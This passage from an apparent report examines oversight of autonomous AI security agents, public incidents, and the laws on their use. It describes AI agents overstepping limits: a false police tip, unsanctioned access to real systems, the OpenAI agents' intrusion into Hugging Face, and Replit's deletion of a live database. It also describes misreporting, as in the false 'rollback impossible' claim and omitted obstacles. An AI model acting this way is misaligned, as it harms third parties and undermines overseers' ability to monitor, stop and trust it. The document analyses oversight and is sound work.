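The survey questions differ too much to give one estimate of how many organisations let agents act alone. Kai asked about automated repairs in general, in a survey about fixing known weaknesses, and some of these repairs may be as simple as scheduled updates. Still, it is surprising that only about half of Arctic Wolf's respondents trusted AI to block an address, since that is about the mildest action a security agent can take.

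People may also be wrong about their own organisation. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed that their AI had a high degree of autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate what their teams allow, but analysts may also not know about everything that runs automatically. Someone whose company uses Microsoft's "Semi" setting could answer in good faith that a person approves every action.

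Defenders seem more comfortable letting AI classify threats than letting it act on them. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Respondents were comfortable with AI classifying threats, but 63% reported significant shortcomings when it detected or responded to them, including false positives and confident but wrong answers. Bromiley (2026) wrote up the results in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* while working for a company that sells AI agents, which makes the unflattering 63% figure more credible.

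*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of published work, similarly finds that the evidence "does not yet support" fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. Microsoft's customers already rely on such decisions, so either vendors have better evidence than they have published, or customers are relying on these decisions before the evidence supports doing so.

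### More findings than people can check

Keeping a person in charge of every decision works only if there are enough people. The British government ran into this problem when nine public organisations spent a month using AI agents to look for flaws in their published software. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including critical weaknesses, for £13,000 in AI costs, or about £32 each. The agents found possible flaws "far faster than humans can validate them".

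If, for illustration, an engineer needed two hours to check each finding, all 407 would take about 20 working weeks. The pilot provides no evidence about how well agents respond to incidents, because its agents had no authority to act on an attack and a flaw in old software can often wait a few days. But a security operations centre has the same shortage of reviewers and less time. The government's teams coped by giving the agents narrow tasks and having them challenge one another's findings before a person saw the result. This makes review manageable, but people don't learn of any real flaw that the agents wrongly discard.

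Many security monitoring centres may already receive more alerts than people can check. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade article, cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals, whose organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. Antipov points out that these are self-reports and that Vectra sells detection tools. If the figures are even roughly right, though, an alert that no agent assesses will often not be assessed by anyone.

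Antipov would let agents investigate by themselves but restrict their power to block systems, lock out staff and close investigations. Restricting their power to close investigations is wise, because people might never look at the evidence again once a case is closed.

### Errors that nobody notices

Survey respondents can report only the mistakes they know about. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 30% of AI users say that the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and another 44% put the figure at 70–89%. The analyst and the AI can both miss the same attack, so agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy. Fifty-seven percent say that a person reviews every verdict before the case is closed, but this doesn't show how long each review takes. As part of their checks, 19% rely on accuracy figures from the vendor.

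Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. AI use outside such a workflow may leave little to check. For example, if an analyst pastes an alert into a chatbot and copies out the answer, the centre may have no record that AI influenced the decision.

Vendors' data have a similar weakness, because customers may not recognise every mistake. Suppose an agent isolates 1,000 computers and customers reverse 10 of the isolations as mistakes. The agent seems to be right 99% of the time. But if customers recognise only 46% of mistakes, as the analysts in Microsoft's trial did with false "malicious" verdicts, the agent made about 22 mistakes (10 ÷ 0.46) and was right about 97.8% of the time. This is not an estimate of Microsoft's error rate, because Microsoft uses more than customers' reversals to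 judge its detections. Missed attacks are harder to count, because the agent takes no action that anyone could reverse.

Reviews with the verdict hidden, as suggested earlier for reported emails, can also help a company estimate what the agent and the analyst both miss. Suppose the agent finds 12 real attacks in a batch of alerts and the analyst finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The analyst found half of the agent's 12, so the analyst's 10 are probably about half of all the attacks:

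Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 attacks, so both missed about four. The estimate assumes that the agent and the analyst miss attacks independently. A well-disguised attack is likely to fool both, which makes the estimate too low. To find out about such attacks, the company has to stage some without telling the analysts on duty.

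## Incidents: wrong targets and late or false reports

Some mistakes by automated defences have become public, usually because the damage was too great to overlook. Few involve the kind of security agent that vendors now sell. Most of the evidence comes from older security products, an automated missile defence and AI agents doing work other than security.

### An antivirus program that removed part of Windows

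At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a routine update that added a threat to the list its antivirus software looked for. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the new entry also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many basic services. The software treated the file as a worm and removed it. The computers lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly.

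Staff learned of the problem when their computers stopped working. The alert contained the name of a real worm, so it was reasonable to suspect an outbreak at first. The Associated Press reported that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's hospitals and medical school went down, and that some Rhode Island hospitals postponed operations. McAfee withdrew the update the same day and estimated that it had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers.

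Nobody at the hospitals had a chance to stop the removal. Quarantine keeps a copy of the file, so they could in principle reverse it, but a computer without svchost.exe could not go online to receive the correction. Technicians had to restore the file by hand at each machine. At 15 minutes each, 8,000 computers would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. A rollback that depends on the network fails if the agent's mistake disconnects the computer, and rehearsing the rollback on a healthy computer would not reveal this problem.

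### Deleted shortcuts and a crash that was not a response

A faulty update to Microsoft's Defender on 13 January 2023 caused a milder error that was harder to reverse. The update affected an optional rule that blocks Office documents from using certain Windows functions that malicious documents often use. The rule began deleting shortcuts, the icons people click to start programs. The programs still worked, but many employees thought they had disappeared.

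Microsoft corrected the rule the same day, but this did not restore the deleted shortcuts. The company then published a script that recreated shortcuts for a list of common programs, and later added a way to recover others from Windows backup copies. An employee's personal shortcuts might still be missing. Although the rule was easy to switch off, the case failed the test of reversal because Defender had deleted the files instead of quarantining them.

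The error affected only customers who had set the rule to block. Those who had set it to audit, which records what the rule would have done, kept their shortcuts. Audit mode is a form of the shadow mode described earlier, but a trial period would not have helped a company that had finished it in December, because the rule worked until an update changed it.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for its security software that made Windows computers crash. The file was released at 04:09 UTC as an update, not in response to a suspected attack, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. As in 2010, many of them needed repair by hand because they could not stay running long enough to download the correction.

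A limit of ten isolations an hour would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because it restricts the agent's actions and not its vendor's updates. Companies can reduce the danger by installing each update on a few unimportant computers first. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. Staging delays protection against new attacks, but a delay of a few hours is usually worth accepting when an update could disable every computer in a hospital.

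### Locked accounts on Easter Sunday

In April 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra, locked people out of their accounts because of false alerts. On 18 April, Microsoft found that it had mistakenly been storing some users' login tokens in its internal logs. A token keeps a person logged in without retyping a password. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. The alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Easter Sunday, 20 April.

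Many customers had pre-authorised Entra to block any account with such an alert, and it did so. Administrators discovered the problem from the lockouts and discussed it online. Some doubted the alerts because the accounts had unique passwords and showed no other signs of attack. Microsoft later explained the error and told customers how to mark the users as safe.

The lockouts were reversible, but they failed the test of understanding because the alert gave a false reason and the evidence that would have exposed it was inside Microsoft. The people who approved the rule could have asked what would happen if many alerts shared one cause. A cap would have helped here too, by requiring a person's approval before the rule locked more than, say, 5% of all accounts in an hour, provided somebody was available at Easter.

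Entra followed fixed rules. Documented cases of wrong isolations or lockouts are much harder to find for agents that choose their own steps with a language model. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents from July and August 2026, all involving AI models that went beyond the limits of a test. Its example of an agent worsening an outage through repeated repairs is a hypothetical scenario from an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that security agents rarely choose the wrong target, because a company has little reason to announce that its agent isolated a healthy server if an analyst soon released it.

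### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The US Army's Patriot missile system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire on them automatically or with a crew's approval. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both of the jet's crew members. The jet had appeared to be heading for the battery, and the system had classified it as a type of missile that homes in on radar.

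According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

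The crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had only the system's own verdict and little with which to check it. They were in a similar position to an analyst who sees "ransomware, 94% confidence" and no evidence, except that nobody can reverse a missile launch. The crew did not stop the launch mainly because they could not tell that the verdict was wrong. More time would have helped here only because new radar data would have arrived.

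On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. An administrator could misread Microsoft's "Semi" setting in a similar way.

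In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited an attack by many missiles at once, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a very small chance of misclassifying each one was bound to produce some errors, just as an accurate agent produces mostly wrong containments when real attacks are rare. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which required changes to the displays, training and rules.

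### A false tip that took 72 days to find

Late reports are easier to study at AI laboratories than at companies that use security agents, because several laboratories published detailed accounts in 2026. These accounts show how long skilled organisations took to notice what their own software had done. They cannot be used to estimate how often a security agent would misbehave, because the laboratories' agents were doing tests, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

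On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of the pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

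ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The length of the second delay is uncertain by a day. Anthropic says it messaged the police on 8 October, but TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

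The tip did no known harm because it went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's oversight played no part in that, and the police did not explain why the tip went to spam. If it had gone through, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent witness before they heard from Anthropic.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not mention ordinary forms. A list of forbidden actions permits everything else, including actions its writers did not think of. The envelopes described earlier permit only the actions they list. An envelope that allowed the model to read pages and fill in forms on a practice site would have stopped this tip, but made the test less realistic.

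Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case among sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the difference hardly matters to the police. A false report from a security agent, such as a notice to a supplier that its server is attacking the agent's own company, would also cause trouble whatever the reason for it.

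Nobody was watching when the model pressed "submit", so nobody could stop it. The event was easier to reconstruct afterwards. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip but found it in their own records once Anthropic told them. Two organisations had therefore held a record of the event since July without recognising what it was.

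### What a search of 141,000 transcripts missed

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the access until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

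Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (complete records of what a model wrote and did) for such cases. The agent found the three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

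Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents again and found no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests, because a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

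A company reviewing a security agent's past actions would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Its staff might search every log they know about and miss those that a branch office stores elsewhere. Before searching, they should compare the list of logs with a list of every system the agent has permission to act on. This check needs no AI, and a similar one would probably have found Anthropic's missing transcripts sooner.

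### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what its staff learned and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert on 27 June, which is described in the longer technical report.

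| Date (2026) | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to agents sharing messages and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the affected service and resumes evaluations |
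| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

OpenAI connected the agents with the intrusion nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. This was 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting. Hugging Face had noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that OpenAI's own software was responsible.

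The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and a person reviewed its alert. But the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' message exchange or what it meant, although the team in May and the staff on call in June had both seen signs of it. The rebuild in July then erased the messages as a side effect, which removed a danger but perhaps also the easiest way for those leaders to find out what had happened.

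IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. It is largely right about oversight. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in June and would have lost little by doing so, but nobody understood the evidence well enough to think it necessary. OpenAI plans to address this by clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Requiring a named person to approve a restart also helps establish who is accountable for the result.

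Some of the consequences could not be reversed. OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public collection on Hugging Face. An administrator can delete the public copy, but not any copies that other people may have made.

### Thirty minutes, then stop

OpenAI has since set a time limit for its most severe alerts. If the people it pages cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. In the NATO design, Blue-17 instead acts if command does not reply. Both defaults are meant to limit the harm when nobody knows what is happening.

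If OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe, the rule would probably have changed the outcome, because the alert was genuine and nobody could have shown it was false. It would not have helped if the alert had been rated lower. The rule also depends on people answering the page, and OpenAI does not say what happens if nobody responds, which is when an automatic pause would be most useful.

Software can also do a lot in half an hour. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. That averages about 73 every half hour over five full days, and the busiest half hours must have contained many more.

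OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A system that detects a misbehaving AI agent and stops it without asking is itself a security agent, so it needs the same scrutiny. The rule for weighing delay against error suggests which shutdowns to automate first. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of severe alerts are genuine, each minute of delay in a genuine case costs $5,000 and people need 30 minutes to decide. Waiting then costs 0.2 × $5,000 × 30 = $30,000 per alert on average. If wrongly stopping an evaluation costs $10,000, a perfect reviewer would save only 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000, so the software should stop it at once. The reviewer would save $80,000 on a large training run that costs $100,000 to stop wrongly, so there the software should ask first. The example supports OpenAI's plan to use different responses for different levels of severity.

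The shutdown system would also have to run outside the agents' reach, because by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result is unsurprising. Anthropic's new safeguards, which blocked all the cases in its October report, have a similar advantage. Neither result shows how well the systems would handle an unfamiliar problem or how often they would raise false alarms. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

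### When the agent's own report is wrong

In these cases people learned late because they received no report or because nobody acted on the one they had. A report that arrives on time can still be misleading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced the omissions.

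An omission of this kind would be dangerous in security work. Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether the attacker reached the payroll server. The agent cannot open that server's logs, so it searches the other logs and reports that it found no sign of the attacker. The report is true, but the analyst will probably take it to mean that the payroll server is clean. Instructing the agent to mention obstacles helps, but it is more dependable to have separate software count the agent's failed searches and print the number at the top of the report.

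In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. After the agent answered his question about recovery, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

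Lemkin learned of the deletion soon afterwards and the data was recovered, so the case passed the test of reversal. It failed on stopping, because his instruction was only text that the agent could disregard. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate practice databases from live ones, which is an enforceable limit. The case also failed on understanding, which could have made the damage permanent, because a person who believed the agent might have given up on the data or started rebuilding it over the recoverable copy.

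Language models can confidently describe a backup without checking whether it exists. The agent may have done this when it answered the question about the rollback, but confirming that would require its logs. After an incident, the analyst should get a backup's status from the backup system, not from the agent, preferably with the time of the last successful test.

These cases show that agents' reports can be wrong, but they don't show how often. The single invented web address in the university study is also weak evidence of the error rate, because analysts questioned so few of the reports. Measuring the rate properly would require comparing a random sample of reports, line by line, with what other systems recorded.

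### Records that do not come from the agent

If the agent misunderstands an event, its report and its log will both contain the mistake. The command unit therefore needs a second account of events, such as the network switch's record of an isolation.

In each of the best-documented cases, people established the facts from evidence outside the agent. The police found the tip in their own files. Hugging Face recovered records of thousands of actions from its own systems, without relying on OpenAI's logs. Lemkin found that his database could be restored by trying to restore it.

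Comparing the agent's report with the network equipment's log can also save analysts time. If the agent reports 12 isolations in a week and the equipment logged 14, the analyst can start with the two missing from the report. If the equipment logged only 11, the case is more urgent, because a computer that everyone thinks is isolated may still be connected. A simple program can make this comparison every few minutes. The comparison works best if the equipment logs which user account gave each order and the agent has its own account that no person shares.

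Independent records show what happened but seldom why, so an investigator still needs the agent's reasoning and the evidence it used. The records may also contain the same error as the agent's report if both depend on one faulty source. In the Entra case, a second product that relied on Microsoft's alerts would have repeated their error.

Somebody also has to read the records. Anthropic's transcripts and the police's files had both contained the false tip for more than two months. The police could not have known that an AI model had sent it, because nothing on the form indicated this. Agents that send messages outside their organisation should therefore mark them as automated and include a contact at the organisation. Recipients could then report a strange tip or baseless complaint the same day, instead of waiting for the developer to search its logs.

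### Which incidents become public

Public cases are a poor sample of all mistakes. Errors that stop hospitals, kill pilots or embarrass well-known companies become public, but people rarely hear about an agent that locked one salesperson out for an afternoon. An attack that an agent dismissed as harmless may never become public, because the victim may not know of it. Missed attacks are therefore almost absent from the record, although in Microsoft's trial the agent's false "harmless" verdicts misled analysts the most.

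Disclosure also depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI published long reports on their own mistakes, which makes them look worse than a competitor that published nothing. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an account in The Verge. Google says the model stopped each time.

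Even a detailed report may cover only part of an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, for an independent analysis of events from 7 to 13 July only. Their 91-page report is useful on how the agents behaved that week. The decisions of late May and 27 June fall outside those dates, so the public account of OpenAI's slowest reactions comes mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, both to protect their systems and because the organisations had asked it to. These are good reasons, but the omissions make Anthropic's report harder to check.

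Most case reports also lack a count of successes, though Patriot is an exception. In 2003 it fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. A commander needs this rate to decide whether to trust an order to fire. A pilot deciding whether to fly needs the rate per sortie, which was about 1 in 20,000 (two aircraft in 41,000 sorties). Neither kind of rate is available for Anthropic's incidents. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not an error rate, because the model probably had no chance to reach a real system in most of those transcripts.

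A company can better estimate its own agent's error rate by recording every action, including the correct ones. If independent reviewers check 300 randomly chosen isolations and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300). If they check only 30 and find none, it could still be close to 10%. Both figures are valid only if the reviewers can recognise mistakes and the vendor has not updated the agent in the meantime.

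## What laws, military directives and standards require

Few laws, military directives or standards require companies to report mistakes made by their network-defence agents, or require a person to approve an agent's actions in advance. Binding rules mostly concern the harm an incident does, whatever caused it. The clearest call for advance approval comes from voluntary guidance.

### The Pentagon's weapons directive leaves out cyberspace

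The best-known American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it does not cover an agent like Blue-17. The previous version, from 2012, also exempted cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

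Even weapons that the directive covers do not need a person's approval for each action. CSIS points out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate.

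The directive's other rules do not apply to security agents. Under those rules, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended environment can require a new review. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The rule on changes would matter most for a security agent, because its vendor may replace the underlying language model several times a year.

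The directive may since have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, especially if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The memorandum does not mention the cyberspace exclusion, so an update could easily keep it. Still, anyone who relies on the exclusion should check the current text.

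Congress may also set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility in both, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. A Senate committee approved the bill in June 2026, but that did not make it law.

### Military orders for defending networks

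Separate instructions cover the defence of military networks. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8530.01* (2016) puts "internal defensive measures", the military term for defending one's own network, under the direction of global, regional and component authorities, where a component is a military service, combatant command or agency. The department's *Cyber Incident Response* (2023) requires it to contain incidents to prevent further damage. This general duty is the same whether an analyst or an agent isolates a computer. How much an agent may do alone therefore depends largely on the orders of the command that runs it.

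Reports go up the chain of command. A component's response organisation reports to the headquarters now called DCDC, which reports to the operations centre of the National Security Agency. Components may not report directly to the civilian warning centres of the Department of Homeland Security. An incident's rating depends on factors such as its effect on operations, where the activity took place and how difficult recovery will be. The listed factors do not include whether defensive software did the damage.

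The detailed procedures are in a 2012 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which lists the initial report before the first response actions. An agent that isolates a computer and then reports reverses that order. Units can record false alarms under the manual's "explained anomaly" category, but a count of them does not show how many led software to disconnect something.

NSPM-11 also applies to AI across the national security agencies, including AI that defends networks. It requires these systems to be controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Reviewing what a system did after it has acted could satisfy that definition. The memorandum also orders a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. That policy was also due within 90 days.

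One White House provision is meant to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help prevent surprises like the Defender update that deleted shortcuts. But it could also make a faulty agent harder to stop, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault at night would have to find someone in the government to stop the agent.

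The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability for mistakes within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The chain of command could investigate when an agent wrongly isolates a system, but the public may never learn of the mistake.

### NATO's principle of governability

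NATO's 2024 AI strategy lists governability as one of six principles, according to *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a report from MRU, a Lithuanian university. The wording NATO adopted for this principle in 2021 includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Jamming makes this difficult, as Blue-17 shows, because command cannot deactivate an agent it cannot reach. The agent would need limits that work without a link, such as an expiry time on each action or an automatic halt after a set number of actions. The principle requires neither and sets no deadline for telling command what happened.

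NATO's security, information assurance and cyber defence policies may contain more specific duties, but these policies are classified or restricted. MRU explains that NATO enforces them through accreditation, in which a designated authority certifies a system before anyone may use it on the alliance's networks. Because the policies are not public, outsiders cannot check whether that authority would accept an agent that takes a lack of reply as permission to act.

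### When a security agent falls outside the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties depend on a system's risk category. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people assigned to oversee one must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These duties resemble the first three of the five tests of oversight. The Act does not generally require human approval before a system acts. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it.

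These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

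Even then, the duties will not apply to many security agents. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, and recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. At a water pumping station, for example, Article 14 will apply to an AI system that stops a pump when it predicts that a pipe will burst, because that system is a safety component. Under the recital, the article will not apply to a system that isolates the pump's control computer when it detects malware, because that system is used solely for cybersecurity. A mistake by either system could cut off a town's water.

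The exclusion is open to challenge because it appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding. The Act's 2024 definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure endangers people's health or safety, which arguably describes an agent that can stop a water supply. The recital also covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity, so a vendor could not safely rely on it for a product that monitors the pump for both malware and worn bearings.

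A hospital's security agent is less likely to count as high-risk, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. An agent built into a medical device might come under the rules for products instead. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Blue-17.

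### What NIS2 requires after an incident

A second European law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, covers organisations rather than types of AI, mainly medium-sized and large ones in sectors such as health, energy and transport. Each member state puts it into national law. It requires these organisations to manage security risks and handle incidents, but it does not specify whether a person must approve a containment. Their directors must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures, which may help keep blame from falling on the analyst, as it does in Elish's moral crumple zone.

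An organisation must report a significant incident to its national response team or regulator in three stages.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact |
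| Final report | One month after the notification | A full description, the likely root cause and the remedies |

An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Anything that compromises the availability of data or services can count, including a mistake by the organisation's own agent with no attacker involved.

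The deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and it is unclear whether an agent's unread report counts as awareness. Suppose an agent isolates a clinic's booking server and reports it at 02:00 on Saturday, but nobody reads the report until 08:00 on Monday. If the report counts, the early warning is due at 02:00 on Sunday, before anyone knows of the problem. If a person has to know first, it is due at 08:00 on Tuesday. The second reading is more realistic, but it gives organisations little reason to have someone read the reports at weekends.

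### American and British rules, and official advice

The main American reporting law for private companies is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once a final rule takes effect, a company must report to CISA within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of making a ransom payment. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final rule to May 2026, so a company should check its current status before relying on these deadlines.

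Federal civilian agencies already have a much shorter deadline. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require them to report within one hour after their top-level response team identifies an incident that may have compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The NIST incident-response guide by Nelson and colleagues is voluntary. It builds on a wider NIST framework that lists both automatic containment and containment chosen by a responder as examples of good practice. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the same framework to AI, including AI used for defence, and is also voluntary.

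Advice can become binding when an order refers to it. The Department of Defense, for example, requires its components to write incident-response plans that are consistent with the NIST guide. A hospital could also make official guidance binding on a security company by writing it into their contract.

The strictest advice on approval is in joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which calls for human approval before high-impact actions. Isolating a hospital's main server would surely count as high-impact. A hospital that let its agent do this without approval could be going against the advice of six national agencies, but it would not be breaking any of the rules described here.

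Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would update the 2018 regulations on essential services. It would replace the single 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. In evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026) objected that the Bill would assess incidents by their effects, such as how many people they affect and for how long, without recording whether an AI system was involved. The group campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development and so has an interest in publicizing AI failures, but its description of the criteria is specific and easy to check.

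PauseAI UK proposed two amendments on reporting. Under the first, a machine learning failure of a kind not seen before in the sector would be a factor in judging an incident's significance, even if someone prevented the harm. The second would require reports to describe the part any machine learning system played in an incident. This would be more useful for security agents, because mistaking a backup for ransomware is a familiar error and would not count as new under the first amendment.

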